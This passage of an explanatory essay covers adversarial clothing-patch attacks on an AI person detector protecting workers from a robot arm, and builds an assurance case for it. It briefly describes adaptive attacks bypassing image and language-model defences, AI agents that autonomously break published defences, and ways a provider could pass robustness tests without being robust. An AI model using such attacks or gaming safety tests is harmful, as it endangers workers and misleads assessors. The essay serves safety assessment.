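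The evidence on person detectors is more mixed. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences against 13 kinds of patch attack. When they adapted the attacks to the defences, SAC, which finds patches and covers them, was easy to bypass, but PAD stayed relatively robust. They explain that PAD relies on a complex model whose gradients are hard to use, and that randomness protected a purification defence in the same way. Carlini and colleagues warn about gradient masking in these conditions, and DiffBreak later overcame this kind of randomness in image classifiers. PAD may be robust, but a provider should want evidence that it withstands attacks that don't need gradients. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for stopping a robot arm.

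The same pattern appears in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations had found success rates near zero for the majority. *AutoDojo* (2026), which covers ten defences for AI agents on five models, also finds that fixed sets of attacks often make a defence look better than it is.

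Adaptive attacks have required scarce experts, but that is changing quickly. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) reported that AI agents working alone could break 13% to 21% of real published defences. A year later, the agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised attacks on language models that outperformed all 30 or more existing methods in the comparison. A provider can use such agents to test its own detector, but anyone who wants to sell shirts with patterns that defeat the detector can use them too. A test report should therefore carry a date and a deadline for repeating the attack.

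### Why failure under random noise is not an attack success rate

The critical probability in ISO's draft is the rate at which a model fails under random disturbances, and it can be very low even when an attacker fools the model every time.

To see why, suppose a simplified model adds up the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, and changes its answer if the total moves by 5,000. An attacker who may change each number by 8 can push the total the same way with every change, moving it by 3,072 × 8 = 24,576. Even changes of 2 would be enough. Random changes of plus or minus 8 mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only √3,072 × 8 ≈ 443. The chance that they move it by 5,000 in the harmful direction is less than 1 in 10²⁷.

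A real network is more complicated, but the attacker has the same advantage of coordinating thousands of small changes. More random testing doesn't remove that advantage. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion. ISO's draft describes its sampling methods as "not sound", meaning that they can find counterexamples but can't guarantee that none exist.

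### Passing the test without being robust

A provider can meet a threshold on paper, without falsifying any results, even if its detector is easy to fool. The simplest way is to set the rules after seeing the results. If five of 1,000 attacks get past the detector, the provider might raise the limit to 1.1% and then justify the change. It might also repeat the test. If the true success rate of attacks is exactly 1%, the detector has a 5% chance of stopping all 299 attempts in one test, but about a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five tests.

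To prevent this, the provider can file a dated plan before the test, with the limit, the number of attempts, the attacks and the reasons a tester may discard an attempt. It should also report every run. Retesting after a real improvement to the detector is fine, as long as the testers search for new patterns against the new version.

An easy test set has the same effect. ISO's draft allows a tester to break the data into regions but requires the tester to justify the breakdown, so that it doesn't skew the result. In the photographs by Zheng and colleagues, the defences scored 30–50% lower when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on than at other angles. A test in which most people stood sideways would have missed much of the problem. The worst angle may be different for a ceiling camera, so the provider has to find it before deciding how people should walk in the test.

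Averages can hide weaknesses too. The three best defences in that study had almost the same mean average precision, but their worst results were very different.

| Defence | Mean | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% |

Jung and Szyller deliberately looked for weak cases. They took training images close to the boundary between two classes, gave them the wrong label and trained the model on them. Then they measured how often a small change to the image made the model switch to the right label. For one well-known defence, this worked on 91.10% of the mislabelled images that the model had learned, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 36.82%. The change only has to undo a mistake that the researchers had forced on the model, so the gap is less alarming than it looks. Their method is better for finding fragile regions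 than for estimating how often an attacker would succeed.

A subtler problem arises when developers optimise for the measurement. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, use the title term for systems that do well on a specified metric at the expense of the broader requirement or their main task. They examined 74 papers that measured an additional property such as robustness or fairness. In 62, the researchers also tried to improve the metric, but only 48 papers studied how this affected other metrics. Fifty-nine gave no advice on how developers should use the metric.

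Roth and colleagues think the AI Act makes this problem more likely. In their reading, it assumes that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately, and that changing a system to meet the metric won't make the system worse overall. A defence that makes a detector miss fewer people in patterned shirts but more people in ordinary clothes violates the second assumption.

The first assumption fails for some patch defences. Some developers had judged their defences by how accurately they located the patch in the image. Zheng and colleagues found that NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at this, kept the attack success rate lowest. A provider that chose a defence for its accuracy in locating patches could therefore have picked one that protected people less well.

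Developers can also overfit to the patterns they know. The defence SAC scored above 50% against the five kinds of patch in one comparison, but only 4.17% against an unfamiliar clothing pattern. After Zheng and colleagues retrained it on a much wider range of patches that still excluded that pattern, it scored 71.29%. The same retraining raised another defence, Adyolo, only from 18.29% to 22.36%, so more varied training data doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

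For the factory, the assessor's new patterns should therefore include kinds the developer hasn't trained the detector on. The same test should also measure ordinary misses and needless stops. Patterns from earlier assessments can still show whether an update has made the detector worse.

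## Arguing that a self-chosen threshold is adequate

Suppose the factory detector passes its test. The most effective pattern the testers found hid its wearer on 3 of 1,000 approaches, which puts the upper bound at 0.77%, below the limit of 1%. If a machinery standard had set that limit, the provider could cite the standard. But ISO's draft leaves the choice to the provider, so following it shows only that the provider chose a limit, justified it and tested against it. An assessor can still ask why the limit is 1% and not 0.1%.

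The provider therefore has to show both that the threshold is right for this use and that the detector meets it. The AI Act requires both. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) cites the Act's rule that providers must test against "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined beforehand and appropriate to the system's intended purpose. Fixing the 1% before the test meets the first condition, but the provider must still show that 1% is appropriate to that purpose.

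### Assurance cases as an alternative to SIL tables

An engineer who follows the SIL tables doesn't have to explain why the listed measures make the machine safe. Adler and Klaes point out that this reasoning stays implicit and can fail when the committee's assumptions, for example that safety functions are fairly simple, no longer hold. They propose that providers of AI-based machinery write an assurance case instead, so that an auditor can check the reasoning for the particular system.

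They also propose that the provider begin such a case by showing that conventional software could hardly do the job, and then that the rest of the system limits the harm from the model's errors. The provider addresses the model's own error rate only after that. The factory's provider could argue that a motion detector can't tell people from vehicles, and that the independent monitor catches most of the people the network misses.

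A supplier's case, with its assumptions stated, can form one module of the manufacturer's case. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that finds workers by their body heat. The camera works only if the workers' clothes let enough heat through, so the supplier may have to restrict what workers wear. A ban on large printed patterns would be a similar restriction.

Adler and Klaes discussed the proposal at a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers, and safety and standards bodies. One problem was that two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same case, because there are no agreed criteria for accepting one. Suppliers may also have to reveal trade secrets, and very few people know both safety engineering and data science well. A checklist can be faster and cheaper than a case. Adler and Klaes recommend trial projects, support for organisations that help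 write standards, and closer cooperation between AI and safety researchers.

Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, consider assurance cases the state of the art for AI safety, but acknowledge that empirical evidence of their value is weak. They also found no detailed published example for AI in machinery. These are good reasons not to replace a working checklist with an assurance case, but they matter less for the factory detector, because no checklist contains the acceptance threshold its provider needs.

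### The complete argument for the person detector

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a top claim should identify the system and model versions, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. The outline below includes such a claim for the factory and uses invented evidence.

- Top claim: With detector version 3.1 and the independent monitor, printed patterns cause at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per operating hour.
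  - Context
    - A dangerous failure means that someone reaches the danger zone while the arm keeps moving.
    - If the monitor sees movement where the detector finds nobody, the arm stops until a supervisor resets it.
    - Separate arguments cover ordinary misses, hardware faults, covered cameras and tampering with the software.
  - Claim: The threshold is adequate. It allows the most effective known pattern a success rate of at most 1%, shown at 95% confidence.
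    - Claim: The specified attack covers what workers could realistically wear.
      - Evidence: Measurements of work coats, a survey of online fabric printers and a factory visit.
      - Evidence: A specification that allows prints of up to 60 × 60 cm on the front and back, designed by someone with a copy of the detector.
      - Assumption: Workers near the arm wear the coats that the factory issues.
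    - Claim: A success rate of 1% is tolerable.
      - Evidence: The risk assessment, which allots 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour to attacks.
      - Evidence: A maintenance log that shows one jam every 50 hours.
      - Evidence: Footage of 60 jams, in which nobody wore a pattern.
      - Evidence: A test in which the monitor detected all 299 people wearing the pattern, including people who crouched.
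      - Assumption: At most 1 jam in 20 leads to an attempt, and attempts are rare at other times.
    - Claim: Someone with the authority to accept the risk approved the threshold.
      - Evidence: A decision signed by the provider's head of product safety and dated before the test.
      - Evidence: Minutes of meetings with the customer and the workers' safety representatives.
    - Claim: No reasonably practicable alternative would be safer.
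      - Evidence: A comparison of costs and risks for a fence, a light curtain, a slower arm and a better monitor.
  - Claim: The detector meets the threshold.
    - Claim: The testers used the most effective pattern they could find.
      - Evidence: A log of the search, including adaptive attacks.
      - Evidence: A check that the same print hides people from an undefended detector.
    - Claim: That pattern succeeds on fewer than 1% of approaches.
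      - Evidence: 3 successes in 1,000 approaches, with an upper bound of 0.77%.
      - Assumption: The 1,000 approaches are worth at least 600 independent ones.
    - Claim: The factory runs the version that the testers examined.
      - Evidence: Matching software checksums and camera settings.
  - Residual doubts
    - Somebody may design a better pattern.
    - Workers may make more attempts once patterned shirts are on sale.
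    - The head of product safety accepted both doubts for 12 months, on condition that the provider monitors them.

The assumption about jams is the weakest part. The 1% is based on a rate of one attempt per 1,000 hours, which comes from one jam every 50 hours and one attempt for every 20 jams. If nobody wore a pattern in 60 filmed jams, the true share could still be almost 5%, or one in 20, so the footage barely supports the assumption. Workers may also behave differently when they know someone will watch the footage.

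The provider should therefore show how far the estimate could be wrong before the top claim fails. With a success rate of 0.77% and a monitor that misses 1 in 100, attacks reach their share of the limit at one attempt per 770 hours. An approver who sees only the figure of 1,000 hours might think the estimate has more room for error than it does.

The approver also needs to see the risk in terms a person can judge, such as one dangerous failure every two years across 1,000 machines. A signature under "attack success rate ≤ 1%" doesn't show that the head of product safety knew how often to expect a dangerous failure.

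The comparison must include realistic alternatives. In this factory, a fence would keep out the vehicles that supply the arm, and a light curtain would stop the arm whenever one arrived. The slower arm and the better monitor are harder to rule out, so the comparison should show what each would cost and how many failures it would prevent. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly calls for well-defined comparators or baselines.

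Using numbers also keeps the claims separate. Wolny and colleagues describe a problem with AMLAS, a popular method for building such cases. It can split a claim about "sufficient" safety into claims about sufficiently good data and a sufficiently correct model, although what is sufficient for one depends on the other. In the factory, likewise, a better monitor would allow a less robust detector. If the provider commits to 1% for the detector and 1 in 100 for the monitor, two people can check the claims independently. AMLAS doesn't define "sufficiently safe", as Adler and Klaes note in an article for KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation. They want regulators to focus on a case's top-level claims and leave the details to providers.

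### Two lines of argument

Adler, Klaes and other researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering recommend making two separate arguments about the risk of an AI component. The practicability argument is that the provider has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable, considering the cost of further measures. The quantitative argument is that the remaining risk is below a numerical target. In the factory outline, the comparison with alternatives belongs to the practicability argument, and the 1% limit and the test result belong to the quantitative one.

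A target and a requirement to take every affordable precaution each make up for a weakness in the other. Under only one of them, a provider could meet a lenient target while ignoring a cheap improvement, or take every affordable precaution and still have a dangerous machine.

The arguments also need different evidence. Adversarial training supports the practicability argument because it shows that the provider tried to make the detector more robust, but it doesn't show that the detector meets the 1% limit. To show that, the provider needs test results from the finished detector, and then records from its use.

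*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022; Kläs is spelled "Klaes" in the workshop proposal) works through the quantitative argument for a car that has to recognise German stop signs. The car may miss at most 0.2% of signs, and the test must show this at 99.99% confidence. To show this with 100,000 test images, the car must miss fewer than 149 signs, rather than the 200 that 0.2% would allow.

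The car may also cross into France, where the test results no longer apply. Since nobody can test every situation outside the intended one, Kläs and colleagues assume that the car misses every sign there. If 0.05% of uses are in France, the limit for German signs falls from 0.2% to about 0.15%.

The same calculation exposes a weakness in the factory's case. Suppose a share q of attempts uses something outside the specification, such as a printed poncho, and always succeeds. With an upper bound of 0.77% for the specified patterns, the overall rate stays within 1% only if

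0.0077 × (1 − q) + q ≤ 0.01, so q ≤ 0.23%.

That is about 1 attempt in 430, and a factory visit could not show that ponchos are that rare. The provider has to include ponchos in the specification, prevent people from wearing them near the arm, or give them their own share of the failure limit.

The quantitative argument is therefore weak for deliberate attacks, though it can still rule a detector out. If the estimated risk from attacks is within its allotted share, the provider has to rely more on the practicability argument. That argument can show that the provider searched hard for better attack patterns, fixed the weaknesses it found and bought protection where it was affordable, but not that the remaining risk is tolerable. A provider without a credible number should restrict the use, for example by putting the arm behind a fence, until safety no longer depends on that number.

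### Doubts that could defeat the claim

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider a case finished only when it is "indefeasible", meaning that the developer has examined all credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Doubts may remain only if the developer has identified them and shown that they pose negligible risk.

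A doubt that could overturn part of a case is called a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a video of a worker in a patterned shirt standing beside the moving arm.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a print that had faded before the test.
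- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion may not follow even from good evidence. For example, the detector's and the monitor's miss rates may both be correct, but the provider can't simply multiply them if both systems tend to miss the same people.

Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to write down a side-claim for each step of the argument, meaning the condition that makes the step valid. For the multiplication, the side-claim is that the monitor misses at most 1 in 100 of the people the pattern hides. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they say that side-claims are often the main source of remaining doubt. This is why the monitor's test in the outline included crouching people in the patterned shirt.

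Another doubt concerns the three statistical results in the factory's case: the detector's success rate, the monitor's miss rate and the share of jams that lead to attempts. Each has a limit at 95% confidence, and the top claim relies on all three. Each procedure may give a wrong limit up to 5% of the time, so at least one of the three could be wrong up to 15% of the time, which leaves 85% confidence for the top claim.

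To restore 95% overall confidence, the provider could require about 98.3% confidence for each result. The monitor would then have to detect all of 408 people instead of 299, and the provider would have to review 80 jams instead of 60. The detector's 1,000 approaches would still be enough, because the upper bound they give would rise only to about 0.93%.

Adding up doubts like this is cautious, but Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend it for assurance cases in general because an argument with many claims always ends up with very low confidence. They now use different formulas depending on how the claims support each other, and treat the numbers as a supplement to checking the logic and searching for defeaters. Adler and Klaes quote a stronger criticism from a review that found "no plausible justification" for relying on such techniques when deciding whether to deploy critical systems.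 The factory calculation is easier to defend than most because it combines three measured limits, but it doesn't include the chance that someone designs a better pattern.

Counting doubts is even less informative. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that reports the number of resolved doubts beside the total, such as 9 out of 10. The method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. A provider could score 9 out of 10 by resolving nine trivial doubts about lighting while leaving open whether the pattern also defeats the monitor.

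Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), suggests finding the serious doubts by writing a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. This helps against confirmation bias, since the people who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass. In the factory, an engineer from another team could write the countercase, given a week, a fabric printer and permission to interview machine operators. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning, assumptions and possible impact of each doubt, especially when the developer dismisses it, so that reviewers can reassess it if circumstances change.

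Bloomfield and Rushby also object more fundamentally to relying on the detector at all. Their usual approach requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they prefer to have conventional devices guard the AI, and conclude that efforts to make AI perception trustworthy don't yet provide an adequate basis for assurance. An assessor who agrees could reject the factory's case even with a perfect test result, because a monitor that misses 1 in 100 people isn't good enough without the detector. The provider would then need a better conventional safeguard.

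### An assessor's questions

An assessor's job is to review the case, not rebuild it, though Bloomfield and Rushby note that assessors may commission their own analyses. Locherer and colleagues say an assessor should be able to examine claims, arguments and evidence in isolation. Like Nessler and colleagues, they suggest using test data that the developer hasn't seen.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) offers advice that also applies to the factory. Reviewers should ideally decide which parts of a safety case are weakest, and how much risk remains, before they read the developer's assessment. Otherwise they may concentrate on the doubts the developer chose to mention.

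For the factory detector, the assessor could ask:

- Why is 1% right for this machine, and what would change at 0.1% or 5%?
- Who could attack the detector, and why does the specification stop at 60 × 60 cm?
- How often do people try, and what evidence supports that figure?
- Who approved the limit, on what date, and what did they know about the possible injuries?
- Which safer options did the provider reject, and at what cost?
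- Did the testers look for patterns that defeat both the detector and the monitor?
- What result would make the provider withdraw its claim?

A bad case may justify the threshold by citing the standard that left it open. "The threshold is adequate because we set it in accordance with ISO/IEC 24029-3" is circular, because that draft standard requires a justification and the provider's only justification is the draft. The provider can cite the draft as evidence that it followed a sound procedure, but it needs the risk assessment to support the number.

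Copying a perturbation budget from research without explaining the choice is another bad sign. A provider that tested the detector at 8/255 because researchers usually test image classifiers that way hasn't tested whether a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern can fool it.

Assessors should be especially suspicious of the attack frequency because it is easy to adjust. A provider whose detector achieved only 5% could obtain a limit of 5% by assuming one attempt per 5,000 hours instead of one per 1,000. Assessors should ask for the jam log and earlier versions of the calculation. If the frequency changed after the first test, the provider has to explain why.

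The assessor should ask who approved the threshold, by name or at least by position, and check that this person could have refused. If the answer is only "the project team", no one person has clearly accepted the risk or can be asked about the decision.

### When to reopen the case

A case describes one detector, one factory and the attacks known at the time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term "contextual doubt" for uncertainty about conditions outside the developer's control, and suggests monitoring the system in use as one way to manage it. In the factory, these conditions include what workers wear, how often the machine jams and which patterns are for sale.

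Bisconti and Galisai want providers to decide in advance which changes require a new evaluation. Otherwise a provider may judge each new problem too small to justify the cost of a test. The factory's rules could look like this:

| Event | Immediate response | What to re-examine |
|---|---|---|
| A new pattern exceeds the 1% limit in a test | Restrict the affected machines | The test result, the specification and the attack frequency |
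| The monitor detects someone whom the detector missed | Keep the arm stopped and inspect the clothing and footage | The test result and the attack frequency |
| Engineers retrain or compress the model | Keep using the old version | All test results for the detector |
| Jams or attempts become more frequent | Recalculate the limit | Whether 1% is still tolerable |
| The factory changes the arm's speed, the monitor or the clothing rules | Repeat the risk assessment before restarting | The limit and the specification |
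| Twelve months pass | Search for new patterns with current methods | The test result and the accepted doubts |

Locherer and colleagues describe an indicator that would help with the second event. It flags a problem when a person detector misses someone in more than a set number of successive frames, for example five. At ten frames a second, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 80 cm in five frames. The provider would have to calculate the indicator by comparing the detector's output with the monitor's.

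The provider should reconsider the argument after a single confirmed case of a pattern hiding a worker, because the worker can wear the same shirt again the next day. One early case doesn't prove that the 1% limit has been exceeded, since at that limit the provider should expect one such event per 100,000 operating hours, or one every two years across ten machines.

The provider should change the limit only if one of its inputs changes, such as the attack frequency, the monitor's miss rate or the chance of an injury, and not because of a poor test result.

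### A new attack raises the success rate to 12%

Six months after the detector enters service, a researcher publishes a better way to compute patterns. The provider prints one and tests it on 300 approaches. The detector misses the wearer on 36 of them, or 12%, compared with 0.3% for the old pattern. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is probably at least 9%, so the provider doesn't need to test another 700 approaches before acting.

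If attempts and the monitor's miss rate stay the same, attacks now cause

10⁻³ × 0.12 × 10⁻² = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour.

That is 12 times the share allotted to attacks and more than the limit for the whole safety function. The top claim therefore fails, and so does the claim that the detector meets the threshold. The old test result is still correct for the old pattern, but that pattern is no longer the most effective one.

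The claim about the specification still holds if the new pattern fits within 60 × 60 cm and a commercial printer can print it. If the pattern has to be larger, the detector still meets its threshold, but the specification may no longer cover what workers could wear. The provider can't defend the top claim by pointing out that the new shirt was outside the test.

The 1% limit doesn't change just because the attack has improved, but it may have to fall if the publication leads more people to try. With ten times as many attempts, the limit would be 0.1%.

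The approval covered a limit of 1%, so it doesn't authorise the factory to keep running at 12%. The head of product safety also accepted the doubt about better patterns because none was known, and has to reconsider that decision.

The comparison with alternatives also needs updating. At 0.3%, attacks caused about 3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, so a better monitor could prevent very few. At 12%, the same monitor could prevent up to 40 times as many for the same price. It may now be practicable, even though the provider reasonably rejected the expense six months earlier.

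The provider should first restrict the machines. It can tell customers to use temporary fences to keep people out of the area while the arm is running, so that nobody's safety depends on the detector. A ban on patterned clothing is quicker but much weaker. By itself, it would have to reduce attempts from one per 1,000 hours to one per 12,000 hours, and the provider has no evidence that it would.

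Running the arm more slowly may help, but the provider has to check by how much. The original calculation assumed that one dangerous failure in ten causes a serious injury. If the slower arm reduces this to one in 100, the share for attacks can rise to 10⁻⁶ per hour. The new pattern still slightly exceeds that, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A slower arm would be enough only if it were combined with a monitor that misses no more than 1 person in 120 and attack attempts did not increase.

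To return to full speed with the same detector, the provider could add a better monitor. It would have to miss at most 1 in 1,200 of the people hidden by the new pattern, because

10⁻³ × 0.12 × (1/1,200) = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1 in 1,200 attempts would take about 3,600 approaches without a miss, or 120 hours of walking. If attempts became ten times as frequent, the acceptable miss rate would fall to 1 in 12,000.

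The provider can also retrain the detector on the new pattern. Success against that pattern wouldn't restore the claim, because the same method can compute another pattern for the retrained model. The testers would have to search again, measure the best new pattern on fresh approaches, and check that the detector hasn't started to miss more people in ordinary clothing.

If none of this works, the provider should withdraw the claim that the detector protects people from the arm, and would have to correct the instructions for use and tell existing customers. A permanent fence or light curtain would then take over the safety function. The factory could still use the detector to slow the arm early and avoid unnecessary stops. A successful attack might then delay production but wouldn't put anyone within reach of a moving arm.
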